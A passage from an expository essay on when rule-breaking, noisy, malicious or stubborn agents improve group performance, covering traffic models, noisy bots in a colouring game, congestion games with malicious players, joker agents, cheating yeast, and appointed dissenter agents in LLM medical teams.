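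The effect also depends on which rules drivers break. *On how breaking traffic rules affects vehicle flow* (2024) describes a simplified model based on observations of drivers in Lima. In the model, traffic flowed better when drivers broke some rules moderately than when everyone obeyed strictly. Too much rule-breaking, or breaking certain key rules, could slow the whole system substantially. A designer therefore learns little from the overall rate of disobedience, because the same rate could help or harm depending on the rules involved.

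Morris Flynn, who studies car traffic at the University of Alberta, told ABC News that a driver who breaks the speed limit to pass a slow vehicle on a two-lane road keeps a long queue from forming. *When slower is faster* (2015) describes the opposite effect in dense traffic that is still moving freely. At 80 km/h, a lane can carry about 22 vehicles per kilometre before free flow breaks down. When one driver brakes, the driver behind tends to brake harder, so a small disturbance grows as it passes back along the lane. Pushy drivers gain a little for themselves but can set off a breakdown that delays everyone. Passing helps in Flynn's example because the slow vehicle is already holding up the drivers behind it, whereas a disturbance can only slow traffic that is moving well.

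All these drivers affect traffic through their own movements. Malicious drivers who help by changing other people's choice of route work differently.

### Noisy bots among human players

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether irregular agents could free people from a deadlock. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions of a colouring game. Each session had a network of 20 positions, and each player could choose green, orange or purple at any time. The group won when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. They had five minutes, and a bonus of up to three dollars shrank as time passed.

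Three colours were always just enough, but groups made up only of people solved just 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. They often got stuck as Jones and colleagues' six agents did, when every player already had one of the colours least common among their neighbours but a clash remained somewhere. These groups succeeded most often when their best-connected players occasionally made a choice that added a clash.

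In the other sessions, Shirado and Christakis replaced three players with bots without telling the human players. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, unless it already had that colour. Some bots instead picked one of the three colours at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The bots took the three best-connected positions, the three least-connected ones or three random ones, with 20 sessions for each combination of placement and randomness. The study's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the full results. In the table, unsolved games count as 300 seconds.

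| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected | 170.6 s, 12 of 20 solved | 103.1 s, 17 of 20 solved | 298.1 s, 10 of 20 solved |
| Least-connected | 267.2 s, 10 of 20 solved | 159.3 s, 13 of 20 solved | 70.6 s, 14 of 20 solved |
| Random | 300.0 s, 9 of 20 solved | 269.1 s, 11 of 20 solved | 297.3 s, 10 of 20 solved |

Only groups with well-connected bots and 10 per cent noise did significantly better than people alone, with a median time 55.6 per cent lower. Groups with the noisiest bots in the least-connected positions had the lowest median in the table, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that a little noise in central positions works best. But those groups left six of 20 games unsolved, and their difference from people alone was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.285).

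One of the nine comparisons could look significant by chance, so Shirado and Christakis first tested the hypothesis that all the groups had the same solution times, and rejected it (*p* = 0.024). The comparison for the successful bots gave *p* = 0.015, which is above the threshold of about 0.006 set by a strict correction for nine comparisons. However, a regression that allowed for the difficulty of each network gave *p* = 0.005. The evidence for the benefit is fairly good, but it comes from 20 sessions of one game.

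Bots without noise reduced the number of clashes, but the remaining deadlocks lasted longer. These bots also made the people around them less likely to try a locally bad colour. Bots with 10 per cent noise reduced both the number of clashes and the time in deadlock. They made well-connected players more erratic and less-connected players steadier. Deadlocks became shorter even between people with no neighbouring bot.

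Bots with 30 per cent noise broke deadlocks but created too many new clashes, partly because they left good colours more often. A random pick matches the bot's current colour a third of the time, so a bot leaves a good colour in about one decision in 15 with 10 per cent noise and one in five with 30 per cent. If everyone else has a suitable colour, the chance that all three bots keep theirs through a round of decisions is about 81 per cent at the lower noise level and 51 per cent at the higher. The noisiest bots also made players throughout the network more erratic, including those with few neighbours, and deadlocks between players lasted as long as in games without bots.

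Shirado and Christakis also tried fixing three well-connected positions at colours they knew to be part of a full solution. These groups solved 18 of 20 games in a median of 133.1 seconds, not significantly different from the groups with the successful noisy bots. Like stubborn agents in a consensus protocol, the fixed positions helped only because they held the right values. In simulations with three randomly chosen fixed colours, 62 per cent of the networks had no solution. The noisy bots did not need to know any part of a solution, since they used only what they saw of their neighbours.

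The noisier the bots were, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours. Players preferred the bots without noise, even though the slightly noisy ones helped the group more. In a further experiment with 340 people, players knew which neighbours were bots. Groups took 153.4 seconds to reach a solution, compared with 103.1 seconds when the bots were hidden. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 20 sessions in each condition, the experiment was too small to rule out that knowing about the bots makes them less useful.

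### Mistakes in the Ultimatum Game

Shirado and Christakis programmed the noise into their bots. Santos, Santos and Paiva (2015), in *The Evolutionary Perks of Being Irrational*, studied agents' unintended mistakes. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder that cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer that knows this offers almost nothing.

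Santos and colleagues simulated a population of proposers and a population of responders. Each proposer offered a fraction of the sum to be divided, and each responder had a threshold, the lowest fraction it would accept. Agents tended to copy more successful members of their own population. Whenever a responder acted, the program shifted its threshold by a random error between −ε and ε. Responders earned the most when ε was about 0.3. Errors of any size reduced proposers' earnings, and large errors reduced responders' earnings too.

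A simplified version of the game shows where the peak comes from. Suppose responders intend to accept any offer, and proposers find the offer that earns them the most. When ε is 0.3, half the errors push the acceptance threshold down, which has no effect because it can't go below zero. The other half raise it to between 0 and 0.3. A proposer that offers nothing keeps the whole sum half the time, or 0.5 on average, while one that offers 0.3 always gets a deal and keeps 0.7. For any ε up to 1/3, the best offer is ε, so responders earn more as their errors grow.

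When ε exceeds 1/3, proposers earn more by risking some refusals than by offering enough to prevent them all. Their best offer becomes (1 − ε)/2, and responders earn (1 − ε²)/(8ε) on average, which falls as ε rises. At ε = 0.6, proposers offer 0.2 and responders refuse a third of the time, so proposers earn 0.53 on average and responders earn 0.13.

Santos and colleagues describe the errors as a source of collective success, which is true of the responders as a group but not of responders and proposers together. Perfectly rational players already reach a deal every time and share out the whole sum, so errors can't raise the total. In the simplified version, errors up to 1/3 leave the total unchanged and shift part of it to the responders. The errors are therefore a beneficial deviation if the designer wants fairer shares, but not if *J* is the sum of payoffs. They help responders only because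 proposers adapt to them, and a single responder that refuses a small offer by mistake loses money.

### How much irregularity, and where

Irregular behaviour can clear a given jam only once, but each further departure from the rule does new harm. Performance therefore often improves with a little irregularity and then falls as more is added, as it did with Liu and colleagues' robots. The best amount isn't always intermediate, though. Agents with many neighbours seldom get stuck, so they do best with almost none. At Abramson and colleagues' crowded junction, traffic flowed best when nobody followed the rule, which is a good reason to replace the rule.

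The placement of noise can matter as much as the amount. In the colouring game, ten per cent noise helped significantly in the best-connected positions but not in the others. Designers could also let agents choose at random only when they have a clash that they can't otherwise remove, so that they leave the solved parts of the network alone. Jones and colleagues tested this and found a drawback. In the six-agent deadlock, only C and D have a clash, so the four outer agents can no longer help. If each agent has an even chance of being one that sometimes chooses at random, the risk of a permanent deadlock is about 6 per cent with this restriction and 0.4 per cent without it. In a commentary on the noisy-bot experiment, the economist Simon Gächter suggested using the same approach to find the right level and location of noise for other networks.

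A designer can set a bot's noise level, but drivers decide for themselves whether to break a rule. *The propensity for disobedience* (2026) models how such decisions spread. When enforcement is weak and breaking a rule brings a large benefit, violations can spread until almost nobody complies. In other cases, congestion and conflict can cancel out the benefit, so the share of violators settles at an intermediate level. Because this level depends on each driver's personal gain, it can easily exceed the level at which traffic flows best. Congestion may also raise it. *Drivers' skills and behavior vs. traffic at intersections* (2021) models how non-compliant drivers make traffic worse, and suggests that this disorder in turn leads more drivers to misbehave.

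## How harmful agents can lead the others to do better

The rule-ignoring pedestrians and the noisy bots cleared jams and deadlocks through their own moves. An agent that only does damage can also help a group, if the damage drives the others away from a choice that was bad for everyone. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) sketches a game in which each of three players can collaborate, defect or inspect. Inspecting lowers the inspector's own payoff and hurts anyone who defects. If one player turns malicious, it inspects to hurt the other two, and with suitable payoffs they then do best by collaborating. Their total payoff rises because of how they respond to the threat, so predicting such a benefit requires a theory of how agents respond, which for traffic is the congestion game.

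### A shortcut that slows everyone down

In a congestion game, each traveller picks a route through a network, and the delay on each road depends on how many travellers use it. Traffic is in equilibrium when no traveller could save time by switching routes alone. Babaioff and colleagues treat traffic as a continuous flow, so a single traveller has no noticeable effect on any road.

The standard example is the Braess network. One unit of traffic travels from S to T, passing through either A or B. The narrow roads S–A and B–T each have a delay equal to the share of the traffic that uses them. The wide roads A–T and S–B always take 1. In equilibrium, half the drivers go each way, so each trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

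Now suppose the city opens a free shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to use it needs only 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, so others follow. The switching stops when all the drivers use the shortcut, and each then needs 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A driver who goes back to an old route also needs 2, because the narrow road on it is now full, so no driver can save time by switching alone. The shortcut has added half a unit to everyone's journey.

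Malicious drivers can't improve matters in this network, because the route that does the most damage to others goes through both narrow roads, and everyone already takes it.

### The windfall of malice

Babaioff and colleagues found that malicious drivers do help in a modified network. It has two routes from A to B, one through junction M and the other through junction N, and a link from M to N that takes no time to cross. In the simplest version, the delays are as follows.

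| Road | Delay when a share *x* of the traffic uses it |
|---|---|
| S–A and B–T | *x*/2 |
| A–M and N–B | *x* |
| S–B and A–T | 1 |
| A–N, M–B and M–N | 0 |

If every driver is selfish, they all go from S to A, split evenly between M and N, and finish on B–T. Each trip takes 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. Driving straight from S to B takes 1, the same as going through A and M, so nobody gains by switching.

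Suppose a malicious player controls a tenth of the traffic and sends all of it along S–A–M–N–B–T, a zigzag that includes every road whose delay grows with traffic. At the new equilibrium, an ordinary driver who goes through the middle faces these delays.

| | All drivers selfish | Malicious tenth, before the others react | New equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.483 |
| A–M or N–B | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.517 |
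| B–T | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.483 |
| **Whole journey** | **1.500** | **1.550** | **1.483** |

At first the malicious traffic slows everyone down. Getting from S to B through the middle now takes 1.05, while the direct road S–B still takes 1, so some drivers switch to it. Others leave the middle at A and take A–T. Drivers stop switching when about 3 per cent of all traffic uses each of these wide roads.

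The ordinary drivers end up better off than before. As long as some drivers choose S–B instead, S–A and the middle road must together take exactly 1. The malicious traffic slows the middle road, so S–A must be faster in equilibrium. By symmetry, B–T also becomes faster. An ordinary driver's journey takes 1 plus the delay on B–T, so it becomes shorter. Babaioff and colleagues call this gain the "windfall of malice".

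They call the malicious player "myopically" malicious because it chooses the route that would hurt the other drivers most if they all stayed on their present routes, without considering how they will respond. A malicious player that looked ahead could split its traffic between M and N like everyone else and keep the ordinary drivers' delay at 1.5. A designer therefore can't expect an attacker who understands the network to improve the other drivers' performance.

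The windfall also depends on whose delay the system objective includes. The malicious traffic takes 2 to cross the network, so the average over all traffic rises from 1.5 to 1.535. If *J* includes those vehicles, for instance because they are hijacked cars with passengers inside, *B* is negative. The ordinary drivers gain only in comparison with the case where the malicious tenth drives selfishly instead. They would do better still if that tenth stayed at home, since their journeys would then take only 1.35.

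### Why malice usually costs more than it gives

*When Selfish Meets Evil* introduced the price of malice as a comparison between worst cases. Babaioff and colleagues instead define it as the rate at which the ordinary drivers' delay rises, relative to its original value, as a small share of the traffic turns malicious. In the network above the price is −1/9, so turning 1 per cent of the traffic malicious shortens the other drivers' journeys by about 0.11 per cent. If the delays on the four congestible roads grow with the *k*th power of traffic, the price is −*k*/9. When *k* is 9, turning a tenth of the traffic malicious cuts the delay from 1.5 to about 1.36. The price falls without limit as *k* grows, but the gain is limited because an ordinary driver's journey in this network always takes at least 1.

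A positive price is easy to produce. In another example from Babaioff and colleagues, traffic divides evenly over *m* parallel routes, and links leading backwards let a malicious driver travel along every route in turn. The price is then *k*(*m* − 1). With five routes and linear delays, turning 1 per cent of the traffic malicious makes everyone else 4 per cent slower. Malicious traffic can also prevent the network from settling. In one case, two identical roads each have a delay equal to the square of their traffic, and half of all the traffic is malicious. The malicious player does most harm by crowding whichever road the others prefer, but the others then move away and it follows them. They prove that an equilibrium still exists, but only if the malicious player chooses its routes at random.

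How much harm a malicious player can do depends on the layout of the network. *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) studies parallel roads with linear delays, where a central planner routes all non-malicious traffic. On these roads, a malicious player can do no more harm than the same amount of selfish traffic. If it controls a tenth of the traffic, it raises the delay for the planner's traffic by at most 5 per cent. Adding a single path that runs through all the roads removes this limit, and the harm then grows with the number of roads.

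In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, Gairing found a much larger windfall than the one above. His games have a limited number of players, each malicious with some probability *p*. The social cost is the average delay of the players who turn out to be selfish. He proved that, with linear delays, the possibility of malice can cut the cost of the worst equilibrium by a factor of up to 5/2, but no more.

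His example has three players and six roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of players using it. Each player has a short option with two roads and a long option with three. If all three take their short options, no two share a road, and each has a total delay of 2. If all three take their long options, they share some roads, and each has a total delay of 5. The bad outcome is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone to the short option would also have a delay of 5. A malicious player uses all six roads at once, which adds more delay to a three-road option than to a two-road one. With any chance of malice, switching to the short option therefore reduces a player's expected delay, and the bad outcome is no longer an equilibrium. In the only remaining equilibrium, the expected delay is 2 + 4*p*, or 2.04 if each player is malicious with probability 1 per cent.

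The good outcome was already an equilibrium without malice, so the threat of malice only removes a bad alternative. A designer could get the same result by publicly recommending the short options, since nobody would have a reason to disobey. The damage malice can do also has no comparable limit. If every player is equally likely to be malicious and the expected number of malicious players is 10, Gairing's bounds imply that the worst equilibrium has between 12 and 15 times the lowest possible cost.

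### Liars who cooperate

The windfall results are theorems about equilibria in hand-built networks. *Cooperation among Malicious Agents* (Rui, Fu and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar effect in a simulation of a city centre with 162 roads, 100 junctions and 200 agents. The agents tell one another how busy the roads are. Malicious agents falsely report congestion on their own routes to keep others away, and some also lie on behalf of their friends. An agent's "malicious effort", in the paper's terms, is the share of its friends that it lies for.

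With 84 or 126 malicious agents, the regular agents travelled fastest when malicious effort was moderate. Rui and colleagues call this the "catfish effect". They suggest, but don't test, that the false reports may keep regular agents away from the malicious ones, and so away from some busy roads.

The simulation compared cooperating liars with liars who work alone. At zero effort, all 84 or 126 malicious agents still lie, each for itself, so the simulation gives no evidence that a city with liars does better than one where everyone tells the truth. The effect is also small, since the regular agents' average delays differed by no more than about 6 per cent across all the settings. A designer with liars already in the network might learn that breaking up their alliances won't always help the honest agents.

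### Getting the gain without the malice

In the windfall network, closing the middle road from A to B would help more than the malicious drivers do. Half the traffic would take each of the two remaining routes, and every journey would take 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, compared with 1.483 when a tenth of the traffic is malicious. A planner who could direct every driver would send a third of them through the middle and bring the average down to about 1.17. However, a designer may not have the authority over roads or drivers that these remedies require.

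Díaz, Mitsche and colleagues asked in *Fear in Mediation* whether advice alone would be enough. Their *mediator* is a trusted outsider that recommends an action to each player. Everyone knows how the mediator chooses its recommendations, but each player sees only its own and can ignore it. The advice works only if following it is in each player's interest.

One example is a version of the El Farol game, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Staying at home always costs 1/2. Going to the bar costs |1 − 2*x*|, where *x* is the share of people who go, so the cost is 0 when half of them go and 1 when nobody or everybody does. Left to themselves, people settle at an attendance of one quarter or three quarters, where everyone's cost is 1/2. An even split would lower the average cost to 1/4, but it doesn't last, because those at home would rather be at the bar.

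The mediator tells everyone to stay at home with probability 1/3, and otherwise sends a random half to the bar. Anyone sent to the bar will have a perfect evening, so they are happy to go. Someone told to stay at home can't tell which plan is in force, and given that advice the two are equally likely, since 1/3 × 1 equals 2/3 × 1/2. If they went out anyway, they would have an even chance of finding a perfect bar or an empty one, at an average cost of 1/2, so they gain nothing by disobeying. The average cost falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and Díaz and colleagues prove that no mediator can do better.

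They apply the same idea to the virus inoculation game from *When Selfish Meets Evil*, where untrustworthy computers that may falsely claim to be protected leave the others slightly better off. Each computer on a grid decides whether to pay 1 for protection. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through neighbouring unprotected ones. Suppose the grid is 1,000 by 1,000 and an infection costs 1,000. Selfish computers leave unprotected clusters of about 1,000, and the average cost per computer is about 1. Protecting every tenth row and column would reduce that to about 0.26, but a computer told to protect itself would do better to refuse and rely on the others.

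Suppose a mediator recommends this plan in all but one of every thousand runs, and in that one recommends a dangerous plan that tells half the computers to protect themselves and leaves the other half connected in one huge cluster. For a computer told to protect itself, the probability that the dangerous plan is in force rises from 0.1 to about 0.26 per cent, because that plan gives this advice to 50 per cent of the computers and the good plan gives it to only 19 per cent. If the dangerous plan is in force, a computer that refuses has roughly an even chance of infection. This makes the expected loss from refusing more than 1.3, so the computer protects itself. The average cost, including the rare disasters, is about 0.51. The mediator's rare, deliberate sabotage takes the place of malicious players, but it harms the computers that follow the dangerous plan's advice to stay unprotected.

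Díaz and colleagues prove that no mediator can improve on the best ordinary equilibrium in the congestion games where Babaioff and colleagues found a windfall. A driver who follows the mediator's advice tends to be on a road when the mediator has sent many others there too, while a driver who always takes the same route meets only average traffic. If roads only get slower as traffic increases, obeying can't be the better choice unless the delays are the same under every plan, and in that case each plan is already an ordinary equilibrium. This argument doesn't apply to the bar, because extra visitors sometimes make it better.

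The theorem as stated requires the delay on each route to rise with the traffic on that route, whatever the other drivers do. The windfall network doesn't fit this condition well because its routes share roads, but the argument still works when applied to one road at a time, so the conclusion holds. Advice can't reproduce the windfall because the malicious traffic changes the delays themselves, and a designer who wants the gain has to change them too.

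### Destroyers in a shared project

In a public goods game, agents choose whether to pay into a common project whose benefits go to contributors and free riders alike. Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011), in *The Joker effect*, added agents that only do damage, which they call jokers. The game takes place in random groups of *n*. Each cooperator pays 1 and produces a benefit *r*, which all the non-jokers in the group share equally. Defectors pay nothing. Each joker destroys an amount *d*, a loss that the non-jokers also share, and receives nothing itself. With *m* cooperators and *j* jokers in the group, the payoffs are

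- defector: (*rm* − *dj*)/(*n* − *j*)
- cooperator: the same, minus 1
- joker: 0

Agents tend to copy types that earn more than their own. With *n* = 5, *r* = 3 and *d* = 0.4, values used in the paper's simulations, each agent earns 2 if everyone cooperates. A single defector in a group with four cooperators earns 2.4, so defection spreads until nobody contributes and everyone earns 0. A joker among four defectors also earns 0 but lowers each defector's payoff to −0.1, so jokers spread. Once nearly everyone is a joker, a lone cooperator keeps the whole benefit of 3 that it produces. After contributing 1 and losing 1.6 to damage, it earns 0.4, which is more than the jokers' 0. A lone defector would earn −1.6. Cooperators therefore return, and the cycle starts again.

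The cycle requires 1 < *r* < *n*, *d* > 0 and *r* > 1 + (*n* − 1)*d*. With these values of *n* and *r*, the damage *d* must be between 0 and 0.5. If jokers do no damage, defectors dominate. If jokers do too much, a lone cooperator can't survive among them, and the population ends up all jokers. Agents must also occasionally change type at random, or each turn of the cycle takes longer than the one before. If they change too often, the cycle stops and the population settles into a steady mixture of types.

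These results apply to very large populations. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (Requejo, Camacho and colleagues, 2012) reports the same cycle in simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 under three different rules for copying others. Under two of the rules, when random changes are very rare, each type makes up nearly the whole population about a third of the time. With the values above, the average payoff is then about 2/3, since agents earn anything only in the cooperative phase.

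With jokers, the population earns 2/3, which is better than the 0 that cooperators and defectors end up with on their own. But it would earn 2 if everyone followed a rule to contribute, and by that standard *B* is negative. Jokers are therefore worth considering only for a designer who can't enforce contributions and whose agents copy successful strategies. Even then, the population spends two thirds of its time on free riding and destruction, and the project has to be one that can collapse repeatedly and start again. The model also assumes that jokers lose nothing by destroying and aren't hurt by the damage, which real saboteurs can't count on.

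### Cheating yeast

Free riders can also help a group directly. Microbes often release substances that their neighbours can use, and biologists call a cell a cheat if it benefits without contributing. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* describes the usual expectation that cheats do better than contributors and spread, leaving a population that depends on the shared substance vulnerable to collapse. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found a case in which cheats made the population larger.

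The experiments used two strains of baker's yeast. Producer cells make invertase, an enzyme that splits the sugar sucrose into glucose and fructose, which neighbouring cells can also absorb. Non-producers do not use resources to make the enzyme, and they had a 4 per cent advantage in a test without sucrose, where it was useless. On sucrose, a pure population of producers grew about 20 per cent faster than one of non-producers, which can absorb sucrose directly but use it less well. Producing the enzyme therefore looks like ordinary cooperation, which puts the cell at a disadvantage but benefits the group.

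MacLean and colleagues then grew mixtures of the two strains on sucrose plates and counted the cells after the sugar had run out. The final population was largest when both strains were present. The experiment measured the population's final size, not its growth rate, although a University of Bath announcement said that the mixture "grew faster". The evidence for faster growth comes from the paper's mathematical model.

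In the model, non-producers help by reducing waste. When nearly every cell makes the enzyme, the sucrose breaks down quickly and glucose levels rise sharply. Yeast turns glucose into new cells less efficiently when there is plenty of it. With some non-producers present, glucose stays at a lower level for longer, and the same amount of sugar yields more cells. Producers also adjust their output to the level of glucose instead of sucrose, so they keep making the enzyme after the sucrose is gone. The benefit of non-producers also depends on cells living in patches, which lets producers get more of the glucose they release.

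In the model, removing any one of these conditions made an all-producer population the best again. MacLean and colleagues confirmed two of these predictions in the laboratory. The advantage of mixtures disappeared at very low sucrose levels, where yeast wastes little glucose, and in well-shaken flasks, where the cells have no fixed neighbours. They couldn't test what would happen if yeast could sense sucrose accurately, so that part of the explanation rests on the model.

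Cheats can raise a group's average payoff if cooperators waste even a little effort when they work together. Suppose two agents stuck in a snowdrift each gain 4 if the road is cleared, and the clearing costs 2 in total. Two cooperators share the work and earn 3 each. A cooperator paired with a cheat earns 2 and the cheat earns 4, the same total of 6. Two cheats earn nothing. With random pairing, full cooperation gives the highest average payoff, but only because it avoids pairs of cheats. MacLean and colleagues point out that a mixture becomes best as soon as a mixed pair earns more in total than two cooperators. If two cooperators get in each other's way and lose 0.5 each, the best population is about 86 per cent cooperators, with an average payoff of 2.57, compared with 2.5 when everyone cooperates.

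Competition between the strains doesn't produce the best mixture by itself. In the experiments, producers would have settled at about 38 to 46 per cent of the population, depending on how well the cells were mixed. The model predicts that this mixture does better than producers alone, but that a different one would do better still. The result may also have little relevance to wild yeast. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them produced invertase.

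The yeast experiment gives designers a reason to check whether contributions are still useful before punishing agents that don't contribute. If agents keep producing something the group no longer needs, a few idle agents can raise the total output. Giving the producers a better signal of what the group needs may help more than having idle agents. In the model, when producers matched their output to the remaining sucrose, the population did best with no cheats.

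## Agents that hold to their own view instead of agreeing

When agents average their readings, the damage from one bad reading depends on whether the agent that holds it keeps averaging too. Ballotta, Como and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization*, worked out both cases for agents whose correct readings have mean zero and variance 1. If one of 100 agents has an extra error with variance 10 but keeps averaging, the error is diluted among 100 readings, and the group's expected total squared error is 0.1. If the same agent never updates, the other 99 all end up at its value, and their expected total squared error is 1,090.

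If those 99 agents ignored everybody and kept their own readings, they would never agree, but their total error would be only 98. Agreeing would give a total error of 100 even if the stubborn agent's reading were as good as anyone else's, because a single reading is a poor substitute for the average of 99. With ten stubborn agents, the rest settle at the average of those ten agents' readings, so ignoring everybody is better only if the extra error has a variance above about 8.8.

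### Keeping part of one's own reading

An agent that ignores everybody also throws away what its honest neighbours know. A compromise between agreeing and ignoring is the subject of *Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?* (2022), by Ballotta, Como and colleagues. Each agent updates by the rule

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = λ θᵢ + (1 − λ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

where θᵢ is the agent's own original reading and the weights *W*ᵢⱼ that it gives its neighbours add up to 1. At λ = 0 this is the consensus protocol, and at λ = 1 the agent never moves. In between, the agent listens to its neighbours but its original reading keeps pulling it back. The rule comes from the Friedkin-Johnsen model of opinions in social groups, where λ stands for people's attachment to their first opinion. It is also what an agent does if it picks the value that minimises

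λ(*x*ᵢ − θᵢ)² + (1 − λ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²

Ballotta and colleagues call λ "competition" because an agent with a high λ treats its neighbours partly as adversaries. They reserve "misbehaviour" for agents that ignore the rule and broadcast misleading values. Holding on to θᵢ still departs from the consensus protocol, but it is a sanctioned deviation because the designer has ordered it.

Suppose two regular agents observe 0 and 2, so the correct average is 1, and a third agent always reports 4. Each regular agent weights the other two equally. Their values settle where

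*x*₁ = (1 − λ)(*x*₂ + 4)/2

*x*₂ = 2λ + (1 − λ)(*x*₁ + 4)/2

The last column of the table gives the cost of the same λ when there is no third agent and the two regular agents listen only to each other.

| λ | First agent | Second agent | Squared error, third agent at 4 | Squared error, no third agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.62 | 2.98 | 6.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.32 | 0.22 |
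| 0.75 | 0.76 | 2.10 | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

(The zero in the last column is the limit as λ approaches 0. At exactly 0, two agents that give their own present value no weight would swap 0 and 2 forever.)

When a third agent is stuck, the agents do better at λ = 0.75 than if they fully agreed or fully ignored each other, but this setting wastes 0.72 when nobody misbehaves. It is a better choice than full agreement if the chance of a stuck third agent is above about 4 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, λ = 0.5 is better still, wasting 0.43 on average, compared with 0.77 at λ = 0.75 and 1.8 under full agreement.

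### Why the best setting lies in between

Ballotta and colleagues split the expected error into two parts. The "deception" part comes from the misbehaving agent's influence on the others' values. It falls steadily as λ rises and reaches zero at λ = 1. The "consensus" part measures how far the regular agents are from weighting all their readings equally. It is large when λ is near 0, because the misbehaving agent's value overwhelms the regular readings, and when λ is near 1, because each agent uses almost only its own reading. With three agents as above and independent readings of variance 1, the consensus part is 1 at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and about 0.27 at λ = 0.5.

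They prove that if the readings are uncorrelated, the best λ is always strictly between 0 and 1. This is true even if the misbehaving agent's reading has no extra error, because the agent still does not average. The best λ rises with the strength of the misbehaviour and approaches 1 when the misbehaviour is extreme.

In many of Ballotta and colleagues' simulations, the best λ was only 0.1 to 0.2. It is about 0.76 in the three-agent example because the stuck agent supplies half of what each regular agent hears, whereas a single misbehaving agent in a network of 100 agents with three neighbours each reaches only three others directly. The best λ rose faster when the same regular agent had two misbehaving neighbours. More links between agents usually reduced the error because regular agents then heard more from each other, but in one type of network the densely connected areas let a badly placed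 misbehaving agent reach everyone quickly.

The designer doesn't need to find the best λ exactly. In the three-agent example, anything from 0.7 to 0.8 costs at most 1.31.

### Comparison with filters

The usual defence against misbehaving agents is to filter out suspicious values. In Weighted Mean Subsequence Reduced (W-MSR), each agent discards the most extreme values it receives before averaging. The designer has to guess how many bad neighbours an agent might have, and the guarantees hold only in well-connected networks. The Secure Accepting and Broadcasting Algorithm (SABA) doesn't require that guess. Its agents store every value they receive and use a voting rule to decide which to accept, but this takes a lot of memory and also requires a well-connected network.

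In the three-agent example, suppose each regular agent discards up to one value above its own and up to one below. The agent at 0 discards the bad value, 4, and moves towards 2. The agent at 2 discards its honest neighbour's lower value as well as the 4, so it learns nothing from either and stays put. The two regular agents agree on 2, with a squared error of 2.

Ballotta and colleagues compared the methods in simulated networks of 100 agents, of which two to twenty misbehaved. They scored each method by its distance from the correct average, and their rule came closest in every network they showed. But the comparison favours their rule in several ways. They deliberately chose sparse networks, where the filters have no guarantees. They set λ to the value that theory gives for roughly the amount of misbehaviour they planned to simulate. The scoring also puts filters at a disadvantage, because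 they usually aim only to make the regular agents agree on some safe value.

Ballotta and colleagues also leave intelligent attackers to future work. Their misbehaving agents send their own reading plus a constant error and some noise, regardless of what the other agents do. An attacker that knew the rule could exploit it, because a fixed λ reduces the effect of a false value but doesn't limit how much damage it can do. If the third agent reported 40 instead of 4, the cost at λ = 0.75 would rise from 1.26 to about 63. The filter would discard the 40 just as it discards the 4, so its cost would stay at 2.

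### Stubbornness in language models

Researchers also use the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to describe language-model agents, although these agents influence each other through text. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fits the rule to networks of these agents and adds a constant for biases that the models show regardless of their starting opinion. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a numerical layer that sets each agent's stubbornness in advance. In tests with four models, researchers could recover the setting from what the agents wrote. Agents anchored to their first opinion also stayed closer to the theoretical prediction, because the anchor absorbed distortions that arise when a model puts a belief into words.

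A designer can therefore choose roughly how stubborn such an agent will be. But a stubborn agent holds on to wrong answers as firmly as right ones. Another approach is to leave most of the team open to persuasion and appoint one agent to object.

### An appointed dissenter among medical agents

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studied teams of language models that act as doctors and answer medical exam questions together. In two earlier frameworks, MedAgents and MDAgents, the agents often settled on an answer without discussing it, which the paper calls "silent agreement". On difficult questions from the MedQA set, this happened 64 per cent of the time in MedAgents and 61 per cent in MDAgents.

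Their remedy is the Catfish Agent, named after the "catfish effect" that Rui and colleagues invoked for their lying drivers. A moderator first rates each question as basic, intermediate or advanced. On a basic question, the moderator answers alone and the Catfish Agent criticises the draft. On an intermediate one, the Catfish Agent joins a group of specialists and looks for missed diagnoses and weak reasoning. On an advanced one, it moves between several teams and chooses its own speciality. The faster and less critically the others agree, the more forcefully it objects. In one case, about a woman with kidney disease, it acted as a kidney specialist and pointed out that the drugs the team favoured didn't directly treat her high blood pressure. The team changed its answer to adding a drug that did.

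To measure the dissenter's contribution, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the design and reran the difficult MedQA questions with agents based on GPT-4o.

| Where the dissenter works | Correct answers | Silent agreement in intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| In the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, in a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
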